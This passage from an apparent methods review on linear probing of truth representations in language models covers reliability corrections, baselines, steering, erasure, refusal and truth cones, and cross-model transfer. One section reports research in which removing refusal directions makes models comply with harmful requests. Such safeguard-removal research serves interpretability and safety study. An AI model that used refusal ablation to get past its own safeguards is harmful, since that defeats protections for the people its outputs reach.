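This calculation assumes that the observed cosine also comes from half-sized samples. If the 0.4 comes from the full datasets, the reliabilities need adjusting, since larger samples give less noisy probes. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) adjusts them with the standard Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which turns 0.5 into 0.67. The corrected cosine is then 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. The formula works for differences of means because doubling the sample halves the variance of their noise. It may not hold for logistic regression, so it's safer to fit every probe on half of its dataset and use those cosines.

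The correction is also sensitive to errors in the reliabilities. With the same observed cosine of 0.4, reliabilities of 0.6 would give a corrected cosine of 0.67, and reliabilities of 0.4 would give 1.0. Averaging over many random splits reduces these errors. Each split should keep the true and false statements about a city in the same half, because otherwise the city's own features enter the two differences of means with opposite signs and make the reliability too low.

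The ceiling on the cosine between two probes depends on the size of their datasets. Bürger and colleagues' lists contain 164 statements about animals and 1,496 about cities. If the animal list gave a reliability of 0.3, a list as long as the city list would give about 0.80 with the same signal and noise. Even if both lists had the same truth direction, the cosine between their probes would be only about 0.49, while two probes from separate lists of 1,496 statements would reach about 0.80. Cutting every list to the same length before fitting makes the cosines easier to compare.

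The same correction works for the mean squared cosine between subspaces of equal dimension. If the two samples are independent, the expected overlap depends only on the average projection matrix for each dataset. Dividing the overlap by the geometric mean of the two split-half overlaps gives the cosine similarity between these average matrices. This equals the true overlap if the estimation noise is spread evenly over many dimensions. The last column of the refusal table is a rough version of this correction, with resampling instead of split halves.

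Two probes trained on the same examples can also share sampling noise, which makes them look more alike. *From Stories to Features* (2026) avoids this when comparing directions for 1,036 concepts by estimating the two directions in each comparison from different halves of the data. In all three models studied, each concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times what its own estimation noise would explain. Park and colleagues could train the knowledge probe on one half of the questions and the prediction probe on the other.

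High reliability doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Both halves of a dataset use the same sentence templates, so a probe that responds to a quirk of the template will be just as consistent across them.

### A matched random floor

Park et al. and Sharma et al. both use random subspaces of the same dimension as their baseline for chance overlap, which is too easy to exceed when activations are concentrated in some directions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, shuffling the labels while keeping the prompts, layer and fitting method the same. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering refusal and awareness of being evaluated, only three results were more than two standard deviations above this baseline.

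The choice of floor can make a large difference. If the activations effectively occupy 100 dimensions, two planes built from differences of means with shuffled labels will have a mean squared cosine of about 0.02, around 40 times the value for two random planes in 4,096 dimensions.

Shuffling the labels within pairs would not give a useful floor for Sharma and colleagues' method. Vicidomini proves that reversing some of the differences does not change the directions along which they are largest, so the shuffled data would keep the structure that the floor is meant to exclude. A better floor would use pairs of prompts that differ in something unrelated to refusal, such as tone. PCA selects the strongest directions, so even unrelated contrasts could overlap far more than random subspaces.

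### How many dimensions to compare

Sharma and colleagues removed subspaces of different sizes from Gemma-2-9B's activations and measured how much each removal changed the model's preference for refusing, both in the subspace's own category and in the others. They used these results to choose two-dimensional subspaces.

| Dimensions | Change in own category | Change in other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
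| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

Two dimensions gave a much stronger effect than one, and a third added only side effects. But the single direction was the most selective, so a researcher who cared more about selectivity would have chosen it instead.

Kumar and colleagues used a permutation test to choose dimensions in their study of arithmetic. They averaged the activations for each value of a concept, such as each possible last digit, and found the main directions along which the averages differed. They kept a direction only if its singular value exceeded the 99th percentile from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. Truth has only two values, so this method would produce two averages and at most one direction. To find more, a truth study would have to compute the difference between true and false separately for each topic and sentence form, and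 shuffle the truth labels within each group.

Any single choice of dimension can still mislead, so it helps to report the overlap over a range of dimensions. For example, two studies might find the same truth plane, with only unrelated noise in all further directions, but t_G might be the stronger direction in one and t_P in the other, as in the models that Bürger and colleagues and Vicidomini studied.

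| Dimensions kept in each study | Mean squared cosine | Sum of squared cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 |

The mean can make the overlap look absent, complete or slight, depending on the number of dimensions. Once both shared directions are included, the sum stays at 2, the number of dimensions the studies share.

Studies with subspaces of unequal dimension face the same problem. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares sycophancy subspaces before and after further training, and cuts the larger subspace down to the dimension of the smaller one. If one truth study kept only t_P and the other kept the whole plane with t_G first, this cut would remove t_P from the second study's subspace and reduce the overlap from 1 to 0. Keeping the larger subspace whole and reporting both dimensions avoids this.

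## What steering and erasure say about shared subspaces

A probe's accuracy shows that a direction carries information about truth, but the model may not use that information. Suppose probes on two coordinates of an activation both separate true from false statements perfectly, but the later layers use only one of the coordinates. Changing the other coordinate would have no effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark's two probes for LLaMA-2-13B came close to this, with similar accuracy but very different effects on the model's answers.

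Interventions change the activations and measure the effect. To a first approximation, adding a·w to an activation changes the model's preference for one answer over another by

a (g·w),

where g is the gradient, which records how strongly that preference responds to each coordinate. The best probe depends on the class means and the covariance, neither of which appears in this formula. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the preference responds equally to both coordinates, so that g = (1, 1). A step of length 1 along the difference of means δ changes the preference by 1. The same step along the logistic regression direction, (1, −0.8), changes it by only 0.16, although that direction is the better probe.

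### Steering, erasure and swapped coordinates

Cho and colleagues ran three kinds of intervention and argue that only one of them limits how many dimensions the mechanism for truth could have. Researchers often present several kinds together as evidence that this mechanism is low-dimensional.

To steer each model, they added the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength between −5 and 5, at every token while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at −5 and 52% at +5, a swing of 9.1 percentage points. Steering along a random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and using only the part of that direction perpendicular to the probe changed it by 0.3 points. These two controls are nearly the same test, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the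 probe. Across six models, the swing was between 2.8 and 10.0 points. With 617 questions, each error rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smallest of these effects is uncertain, though using the same questions at every strength reduces the uncertainty.

The steering result shows that this direction affects the answers. It would look the same if the model used one truth dimension or ten.

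In an erasure test, Cho and colleagues removed the correctness direction from the activations and trained a new probe. Its AUROC was 0.48 to 0.51, about chance, in all five models tested, so detection with a linear probe depends on what they removed. They note that the result can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one, because removing one direction is always enough to erase a two-class label. The test also measures only what a probe can detect. Testing whether the model's own answers need the direction would require removing it while the model is answering.

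The third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for a subspace that the model's prediction depends on. It takes the activations of two examples, one correct and one incorrect, and replaces the first example's coordinates in a k-dimensional subspace with the second's:

x₁ → x₁ + RRᵀ(x₂ − x₁).

The columns of R are k perpendicular unit vectors, so RRᵀ projects onto the subspace, and the swap leaves everything outside it unchanged. Training adjusts R so that the swap flips the prediction from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Cho and colleagues repeated this search for nine values of k from 1 to 32, at one layer of each model.

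| Model | Best number of dimensions | AUROC at the best number | AUROC at 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models. The lower scores at 32 dimensions are probably due to fitting problems. If the swap covered every dimension, the later layers would receive the second example's full activation, and the prediction should follow it. Extra dimensions therefore can't weaken an ideal swap, but they give the search more ways to overfit. The sweep is good evidence that a few dimensions are enough, but weaker evidence that the model uses no others. The scores are AUROCs, which don't directly measure how often the model's written answer changes.

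The bound of five applies within TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues did not test whether a subspace found on one dataset has the same effect on another, and they did not vary negation. DAS would make both tests straightforward. A researcher could learn R from affirmative statements, swap coordinates between negated ones, and see whether the predictions flip in the right direction. If this worked with a subspace of the same size, it would be stronger evidence of sharing than a small principal angle, because it would show that the later layers use the subspace the same way for both kinds of statement.

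### Cones of directions that flip an answer

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched directly for several perpendicular directions that each change a model's answers about truth. They adapted a method that Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. The directions they found define a cone, which contains every combination of those directions with no negative weights. It excludes the reverse of each direction, which would push the answer the other way.

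The models saw simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and had to answer "Yes" or "No". Training searched for directions v that minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

- an addition loss, which is low if adding v to the activations of a false statement makes the model answer "Yes"
- an ablation loss, which is low if projecting v out of the activations of a true statement makes it answer "No"
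- a retention loss, which is low if the intervention barely changes the model's replies to unrelated instructions, over 30 tokens.

To test a cone, Yu and colleagues sampled 64 random directions from it and projected each one out at every layer and token. The table shows the average percentage of correctly answered statements that the model then answered incorrectly. The one-dimensional column uses the difference-of-means direction.

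| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, almost any direction in a five-dimensional cone flips the answer. Success rates fall in the two smallest models, which Yu and colleagues attribute to later directions picking up unrelated features. That explanation fits Gemma-2-2B, where the rate drops steadily after two dimensions. But in Qwen2.5-3B, the four-dimensional cone works much better than the two-dimensional one, so at least some of the low rates probably come from unsuccessful searches.

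The cones overlap little with the difference-of-means direction. In Gemma-2-9B and a Qwen2.5 model, that direction's cosine with the first axis of each cone was between 0.12 and 0.23 in absolute value, and its cosine with every other axis was below 0.00000001. Yu and colleagues interpret the near-zero values as evidence that the other axes encode additional structure. However, two random directions in Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, more than a million times larger. The near-zero values are the size of rounding errors, so the procedure must have forced these axes to be perpendicular to the difference of means.

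Only the cone's first axis overlaps with the difference-of-means direction, so comparing whole subspaces would not have revealed a closer relationship. The principal angle between that direction and the span of the cone is 77 to 83 degrees. Both reliably flip the same answers, even though an angle that large would suggest they are mostly unrelated.

The losses also don't separate truth from agreement. A direction that only made the model more inclined to say "Yes" would satisfy both losses without representing truth. Adding it would turn "No" into "Yes" on a false statement, and removing it could turn "Yes" into "No" on a true one. Yu and colleagues found that using "true" and "false" as the answers made no significant difference, and that without restrictions the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". So the directions aren't tied to particular words, but they could still represent agreement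 in general. A better control would tell the model to answer "No" to true statements, because a truth direction and an agreement direction should then have opposite effects.

### One mechanism or several

Five perpendicular directions can all flip an answer even if the model has a single truth mechanism. Suppose the preference for "Yes" responds to activations along one gradient g, and five perpendicular unit vectors each have a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with it. Adding any one of them moves the preference 45% as far as an equally large step along g. Any combination without negative weights also moves it in the same direction, and the combination with equal weights points along g. The five vectors form a cone like those Yu and colleagues found, although the model computes only one quantity. With more vectors, each has a smaller effect, which would also explain why the rates fall in some models.

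Wollschläger and colleagues developed a test for whether perpendicular directions work separately, using refusal instead of truth. If u and v are perpendicular, projecting v out of an activation leaves its component along u unchanged:

u·(x − (v·x)v) = u·x.

This holds only at the layer where the projection takes place. Later layers may use the information along v to compute what they write along u. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests through Gemma 2 2B, removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions at every layer, and tracked the cosine between the last token's activation and the other direction. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, so the two were linked even though they were perpendicular.

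Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. With this condition added to the training loss, they still found several refusal directions, each better than a random direction at getting models to comply with harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once raised compliance further, and removing four or more raised it more than removing the difference-of-means direction did. The researchers take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms.

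If two directions fail this test by affecting each other, they are not separate mechanisms, but two directions that pass could still feed into one decision. For example, a model might refuse when the sum of two unrelated signals exceeds a threshold. Removing one signal would leave the other unchanged, and removing both would have a larger effect than removing either alone. Yu and colleagues report no such test for their truth cones, so their results don't show whether the axes are separate mechanisms or several ways of influencing the same mechanism.

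### General and domain-specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares the effects of steering with the two kinds of direction that its two-stage probing procedure separates. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, a dataset they had not used to find the directions. For each question, they measured how much steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

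The 14 domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. The helpful directions made the wrong answer less likely without changing the probability of the correct one. The paper reports that the effects are modest and don't reliably change which answer the model prefers.

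The paper's proposed explanation is that SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, while the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophantic lying hurt even more than the general one, which supports this explanation. The paper also suggests that only domain-specific directions may affect the model's answers.

Effects this small need careful controls. The researchers used a strength of −2, so they subtracted each direction instead of adding it. Adding it would reverse every effect under the first-order formula, so the result depends on which end of each direction represents truth. Steering at +2, and steering with random directions of the same length, would show whether the general direction specifically reduces accuracy.

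If the effects are real, they also make it less clear what "domain-specific" means. These directions mostly fail as probes outside their own domain, so it is surprising that steering with them would help on a new set of general-knowledge questions. Either the directions are less specific than their probe accuracy suggests, or a direction's accuracy as a probe poorly predicts its effect when steering.

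### The best probe and the best steering direction

The difference between probing and steering can be measured with a family of directions that runs from one to the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, defined the family as

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, scaled to length 1,

where Σ is the covariance within the true and false groups and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w(λ) is the difference-of-means direction. As λ approaches 0, w(λ) approaches Σ⁻¹δ, which is the logistic regression direction in the Gaussian case. (With fewer examples than dimensions, as here, Σ has no inverse, so the family needs some λ above 0.) In the two-coordinate example, w(λ) is (1 + λ, −0.8) up to length, and the AUROC falls from 0.99 at λ = 0 to 0.975 at λ = 1 and towards 0.92 as λ grows.

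They tested 13 values of λ, as well as δ itself, in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They measured truthfulness on TruthfulQA by how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. Because a larger push usually has a larger effect, they compared all directions at the same side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. Random-direction controls like the one in Cho and colleagues' experiment lack this adjustment, and a random push of the same length may simply disturb the model less.

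The table gives the steering effect of three directions as a multiple of the effect of δ. The symbol τ denotes the average variance per dimension within the groups, and the numbers in parentheses are predictions from a formula explained below.

| Model | AUROC of the best probe | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = 10τ | Effect at λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 0.21 (0.38) | 0.74 (0.74) | 1.00 (0.96) |
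| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | 0.25 (0.33) | 0.80 (0.79) | 1.12 (1.11) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | 0.64 (0.33) | 1.07 (0.53) | 1.03 (0.58) |

The best probes were near λ = τ, where steering worked only 21% to 64% as well as with δ. The best steering directions were much closer to δ. Sadeghi and Becker found the same order for the sentiment of reviews, and it held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where δ did not steer truthfulness at all.

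The prediction assumes that only the part of the push along δ matters, or equivalently that g is parallel to δ. The relative effect of w(λ) is then its cosine with δ, multiplied by how much harder it can push for the same side effect. Across both concepts, directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ and could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. This predicts the truthfulness results well in LLaMA and Qwen, except that the best probes steer even less than expected.

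The predictions for Gemma are too low because its δ contains a large component that neither separates the groups nor steers the model. Gemma's δ has an AUROC of only 0.60 as a probe for truthfulness, yet it still changes the model's answers.

The best steering direction depends on the prompt. In the main experiment, the steering prompts included an instruction that the probe texts lacked. When Sadeghi and Becker removed it, the best steering directions were still closer to δ than the best probes in all three models. But the effect of δ in Gemma dropped from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at λ = τ now steered 1.3 times as well as δ. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable default for steering, but not always the best choice. All the truthfulness directions come from TruthfulQA, so the results don't show whether they would steer equally well on other datasets.

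These findings suggest another reason why the general direction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* steered poorly. The paper's main probes use logistic regression, and a probe for many domains has to correct for more kinds of variation than a probe for one. Repeating the experiment with differences of means would show whether the poor steering comes from the general direction itself or from the method used to find it.

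### Comparing a probe with a steering vector

In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the probe and the steering vector come from the same labelled examples in the same model, yet the angle between them is 63 to 76 degrees. The whole difference comes from the covariance adjustment. If one study published the probe and another the steering vector, a reader could easily conclude that the studies had found two different concepts of truth.

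A probe's weight vector describes how to read a signal, including which coordinates to subtract as noise. To find the direction in which the activations themselves change with the signal, a researcher can multiply the weight vector by Σ. In the two-coordinate example, this turns (1, −0.8) into

(1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0),

which is parallel to δ. The cosine between the probe and δ rises from 0.78 to 1. Sadeghi and Becker give the general result for the unregularized direction, Σ⁻¹δ. For a member of their family, multiplying by Σ + λI recovers δ exactly. With a trained probe and a covariance estimated from few examples, the match will only be approximate, so it is safer to calculate a difference of means from the probe's training data and compare that with the steering vector.

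Comparing whole subspaces doesn't remove the problem, because two studies can use the same datasets and still get subspaces that overlap little. Suppose one study trains a probe on each of ten datasets, and the other computes each dataset's difference of means, δ. Suppose also that the ten probes are perpendicular to one another, and so are the ten δs. If each probe has a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with its own dataset's δ and 0 with the other δs, the mean squared cosine between the two subspaces is only 0.06 to 0.21.

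Covariance is a less likely explanation for the low cosines between Yu and colleagues' cones and the difference of means. Their search optimized the model's answers directly and never fitted a classifier to the activations, so nothing pushed it to correct for noise. Many perpendicular directions can influence the same answer, which is enough to explain the small overlap.

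## Comparing truth representations between models

The angle between two probes trained at the same layer of one model is meaningful because both probes use the same axes. This comparison doesn't work across models, which don't share axes. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions and Qwen2-7B's have 3,584, so the cosine between their probes is undefined. Even when two models' activations have the same number of dimensions, the cosine is meaningless because each model's axes are an arbitrary result of its training.

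If someone rotates a model's activation space at random and adjusts the weights to compensate, the rotated copy gives the same answers as the original, and the angles between its probes stay the same. But the cosine between a truth probe in the original and the corresponding probe in the copy is typically near zero, as it is for two random directions. The principal angles between the two models' truth planes would be close to 90 degrees for the same reason. Models fine-tuned from a common base can be compared more directly, because they largely keep the base model's axes.

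### Three ways to compare models

The most direct remedy is to fit a map between the two spaces. The researcher runs the same texts through models A and B, saves the activations h_A and h_B, and finds a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in M. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only a rotation or reflection. When the widths differ, it uses the nearest equivalent, a matrix with perpendicular columns or rows. The researcher can then map a direction from A to B and measure its angle to B's own direction or test how well it works in B.

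The texts used to fit the map should be unrelated to the truth labels. If they are the true and false statements themselves, the difference between the two groups helps align the models' truth directions, so some of the agreement comes from the fitting. There should also be more texts than dimensions, since regression can otherwise fit the texts almost perfectly even when the models' representations are unrelated.

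CCA and CKA don't need a map between the models because they compare the statements' coordinates rather than the axes. As with comparisons within one model, the shared truth label raises both scores unless the researcher computes them separately for true and false statements.

A researcher can also compare two models by the angles between truth directions within each model. Truth directions for ten topics give 45 pairwise cosines per model. Rotating a model's axes leaves these cosines unchanged, so the researcher can correlate the 45 values from one model with the 45 from the other.

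### Three claims called universality

Calling truth representations "universal" across models can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that truth takes up the same number of dimensions in each model. Bürger and colleagues found two-dimensional planes in several model families, which is evidence for this claim. A stronger claim is that corresponding truth directions have the same angles to one another in each model. The strongest is that a map fitted to align the models on unrelated text also carries one model's truth subspace onto the other's.

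Two models can represent truth in the same number of dimensions but with different angles between the truth directions. Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3-8B both have a truth plane. Vicidomini found that the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is negative in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas it is probably positive in LLaMA3-8B.

Two models' truth directions can have the same arrangement even when alignment fails. If the models have identical tables of cosines between their truth directions, some rotation carries one set of directions exactly onto the other. But finding that rotation requires the truth directions themselves, and the rotation that best matches the two models on ordinary text might not align those directions. Fitting the rotation on other data is even more important when comparing whole subspaces, because an unrestricted rotation can always match them.

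### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

Sadeghi and Becker tested alignment for single directions, using two transfer rules from earlier work. A steering vector δ is a displacement. Moving model A's activation from h_A to h_A + δ moves the mapped activation by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = M δ,

so a steering vector travels by the forward map, from A to B.

A probe w turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. To use it in model B, the researcher has to estimate h_A from h_B, which requires a map in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. The score is then

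w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The last term is the same for every statement, so it doesn't affect the ranking. We can therefore transfer the probe to the other model by multiplying it by Nᵀ, the transpose of the reverse map.

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose model B has the same two coordinates as model A, but with the first doubled and the second halved. The vector (1, −0.8) becomes (2, −0.4) when carried over as a steering vector and (0.5, −1.6) when carried over as a probe, and the angle between these results is 61 degrees. The two rules always agree if the forward map is a rotation Q. The reverse map is then Qᵀ, whose transpose is Q, so both rules give Qw.

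### How well truth directions transfer

Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text. They fitted the forward and reverse maps separately, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness (from TruthfulQA) and review sentiment between all six ordered pairs of models.

A carried probe's score is the amount by which its AUROC exceeds 0.5, divided by the same amount for the target model's own probe. For steering, the score is the effect of the carried difference of means divided by the effect of the target's own, at the same side effect on neutral text. A score of 1 means the carried direction works as well as the target's own. The table gives the truthfulness results, including those from using each rule for the wrong kind of direction.

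| From and to | Probe, transposed reverse map | Probe, forward map (wrong rule) | Probe, Procrustes | Steering, forward map | Steering, transposed reverse map (wrong rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
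| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

Across both concepts, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. Carried steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. Truthfulness probes carried into Gemma with the wrong rule, the forward map, kept only 10%, so using that rule could have led to the opposite conclusion about probes.

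The steering result is less clear than the count of 11 suggests. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and below 0.5 as weak sharing. By those criteria, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between 0.5 and 0.8. AUROC also makes probes look more robust than they are. A probe with an AUROC of 0.96 that loses a third of its separation between true and false still has an AUROC of 0.88, which is 82% of the original advantage over chance. Carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation and, by that measure, beat steering in nine cases, including all six for truthfulness.

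Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. They accounted for 48% to 70% of the variance in new neutral text, but only 13% to 26% in the TruthfulQA texts. Each of the three models appears in several pairs, so the 12 cases are not independent.

The probe result is good evidence that these models share linear information about which TruthfulQA answers are correct. It doesn't show that truth is unusually universal, since sentiment probes kept 86% to 91%, and probes for whether a model can answer a trivia question kept 89% to 96%. The source and target probes also both come from TruthfulQA, so a probe that responds to some quirk of the dataset's correct answers, such as cautious wording, could transfer just as well. Testing the transferred probe on a different dataset in the target model would help rule this out.

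### What the Procrustes control adds

Truthfulness probes transferred with a Procrustes map scored within 0.02 of those transferred with ridge regression in every pair. The Procrustes map is a rotation, which can't stretch some dimensions and shrink others, so truthfulness probes don't need such adjustments to transfer. Sentiment probes transferred into Gemma did need them, with ratios of 0.57 and 0.76 for Procrustes and 0.86 and 0.91 for ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the Procrustes map. Doing so would compare probing and steering under the same mapping rule.

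Even after alignment, a carried direction can have a low cosine with the target model's own direction and still have much of the same effect. In 10 of the 12 cases, the carried difference of means was closer to the target's own than at least 95% of directions computed with shuffled labels, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.81. In the two sentiment cases into Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, yet the carried vectors had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own. This is probably because most of Gemma's own difference of means lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

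These are all single directions. To test alignment for a whole truth plane, a researcher could use Procrustes to map the general and polarity-sensitive directions into the target model, then measure the principal angles between the plane they span and the target model's own truth plane. Repeating the procedure with shuffled truth labels in the source model would give a baseline. With a ridge map, the researcher would also have to decide whether to treat the plane's basis vectors as probes or steering vectors, because the two are mapped by different rules, which could turn the same source plane into different planes in the target model.

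### Transfer without a fitted map

Cho and colleagues found much worse transfer. A GPT-2 probe had an AUROC of 0.59 on the activations of GPT-2-Medium, whose own probe reached 0.68, and transfer in the other direction gave 0.50. Between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, they used a projection to a common dimension and got AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.48. They conclude that models share the number of dimensions and the form of the separation (a shift between two means), but not the probe.

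Projecting to a common dimension gives both models' activations the same number of coordinates, but it matches the axes only if the researcher fits the projection on the same texts in both models. If each model is projected separately, a probe transferred from one to the other is effectively a random direction. In five dimensions, for example, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.45 with the best probe. If activations vary equally in all five dimensions and the best probe has an AUROC of 0.68, the random direction scores about 0.58 or 0.42. Without a fitted map, scores from 0.44 to 0.59 are therefore unsurprising, even between models that represent truth in the same way. The same problem would arise between GPT-2 and GPT-2-Medium, since OpenAI trained them separately and they don't share axes.

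The missing map is a plausible explanation, but the models also differ more than those in Sadeghi and Becker's study. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as Qwen2-7B, and has no instruction tuning. It may represent less about which answers are correct. Fitting a map between the two models on neutral text and using it to transfer the same probe would distinguish these explanations. If the probe's accuracy stayed near chance with a map that transferred other probes well, the evidence that the models have different truth directions would be much stronger.

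### Truthful heads in model families

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads instead of the residual stream. Attention heads are units within each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B each have 1,024 of them. For each head, the researchers trained a probe on its output to distinguish answers that fit a supplied text or image from hallucinated ones. The probe's accuracy is the head's Truth Score.

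When the researchers probed a base model and a model fine-tuned from it, or two models fine-tuned from the same base, with matching data, the Truth Scores of corresponding heads had correlations of about 0.77 to 0.98. When the datasets differed, the correlation between Vicuna-7B and its image-reading descendants was 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, it was only 0.04 to 0.08. Fine-tuning had barely changed the heads' weights, which probably explains the agreement between related models.

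The near-zero correlation with Mistral is harder to interpret, because the order of heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the axes. If Mistral had the same heads as Vicuna but in a different order within each layer, the correlation would reflect only differences between layers.

Choi and colleagues then used Procrustes to align the two models. They put each model's probe weights in a table, with one row per head, and found the rotation that best matched Vicuna's table to Mistral's. They applied the rotated Vicuna probes to Mistral's heads and compared the resulting accuracies with Mistral's own Truth Scores. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31. They conclude that the two families partly share the representation but express it along different axes.

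This rotation is weaker evidence than a map fitted on neutral text because it aligns probe weights rather than activations. Mistral's probe weights are learned from truth labels, so the rotation already contains information about what separates true from false statements in Mistral. The rotation also matches attention heads by their index numbers, which are arbitrary.

Even unrelated probe weights would partly match after this procedure. For n heads with D weights each, the average cosine between random rows after the best rotation is about

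0.85 √(D/n).

With 1,024 heads and 128 weights per head, this cosine is 0.30. A probe with that cosine to a head's own probe will usually beat chance if the head carries a strong signal, but not if it carries none. The accuracies of such probes could therefore correlate with Mistral's Truth Scores even if the models shared no representation. The cosine of 0.30 and the correlation of 0.31 measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. Shuffling Vicuna's heads before fitting the rotation would show how much of the increase is due to chance, but Choi and colleagues don't report this baseline.

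### The arrangement of truth axes by topic

Vicidomini compared 14 models with up to about three billion parameters, using the angles between truth directions within each model. The statements came from CounterFact and were grouped into 33 relations, such as mother tongue, citizenship and manufacturer. For each relation, Vicidomini took 60 pairs of true and false statements and found the direction along which the differences within pairs were largest. Vicidomini calls these 33 directions truth axes. Each model has 528 cosines, one for each pair of axes.

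These cosines were positively correlated in all 91 pairs of models. Vicidomini corrected each correlation for noise with the same formula as for split-half cosines. Here, the reliabilities in the formula measure how well each model's pattern repeats when the 60 statement pairs are drawn again. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.983, with a mean of 0.798. They averaged 0.861 for pairs from the same model family and 0.786 for pairs from different families.

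The choice of relations is a bigger concern than the noise correction. The reliabilities average about 0.87, so the mean correlation would still be roughly 0.7 without the correction. However, the main figures include only relations whose axis has an AUROC above 0.6 in both models. In OLMo-2-1B, this leaves 13 of the 33 relations, and 78 cosines instead of 528. The filter is reasonable because an axis for facts a model hasn't learned is mostly noise, but it means the agreement applies only to relations the models handle well.

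Vicidomini also had to choose a sign for each axis, and chose the signs that made the axes within a model agree as much as possible. This step uses no truth labels, so a positive cosine between two axes doesn't guarantee that both point from false to true.

More seriously, the arrangement may reflect the meanings of the answer words. The statements in a pair give different answers, such as "French" and "Italian", so the largest difference between their activations may partly represent which language each statement names. Relations such as mother tongue, languages spoken and official language share many answers, so their axes could be similar in every model even if the models represented truth quite differently.

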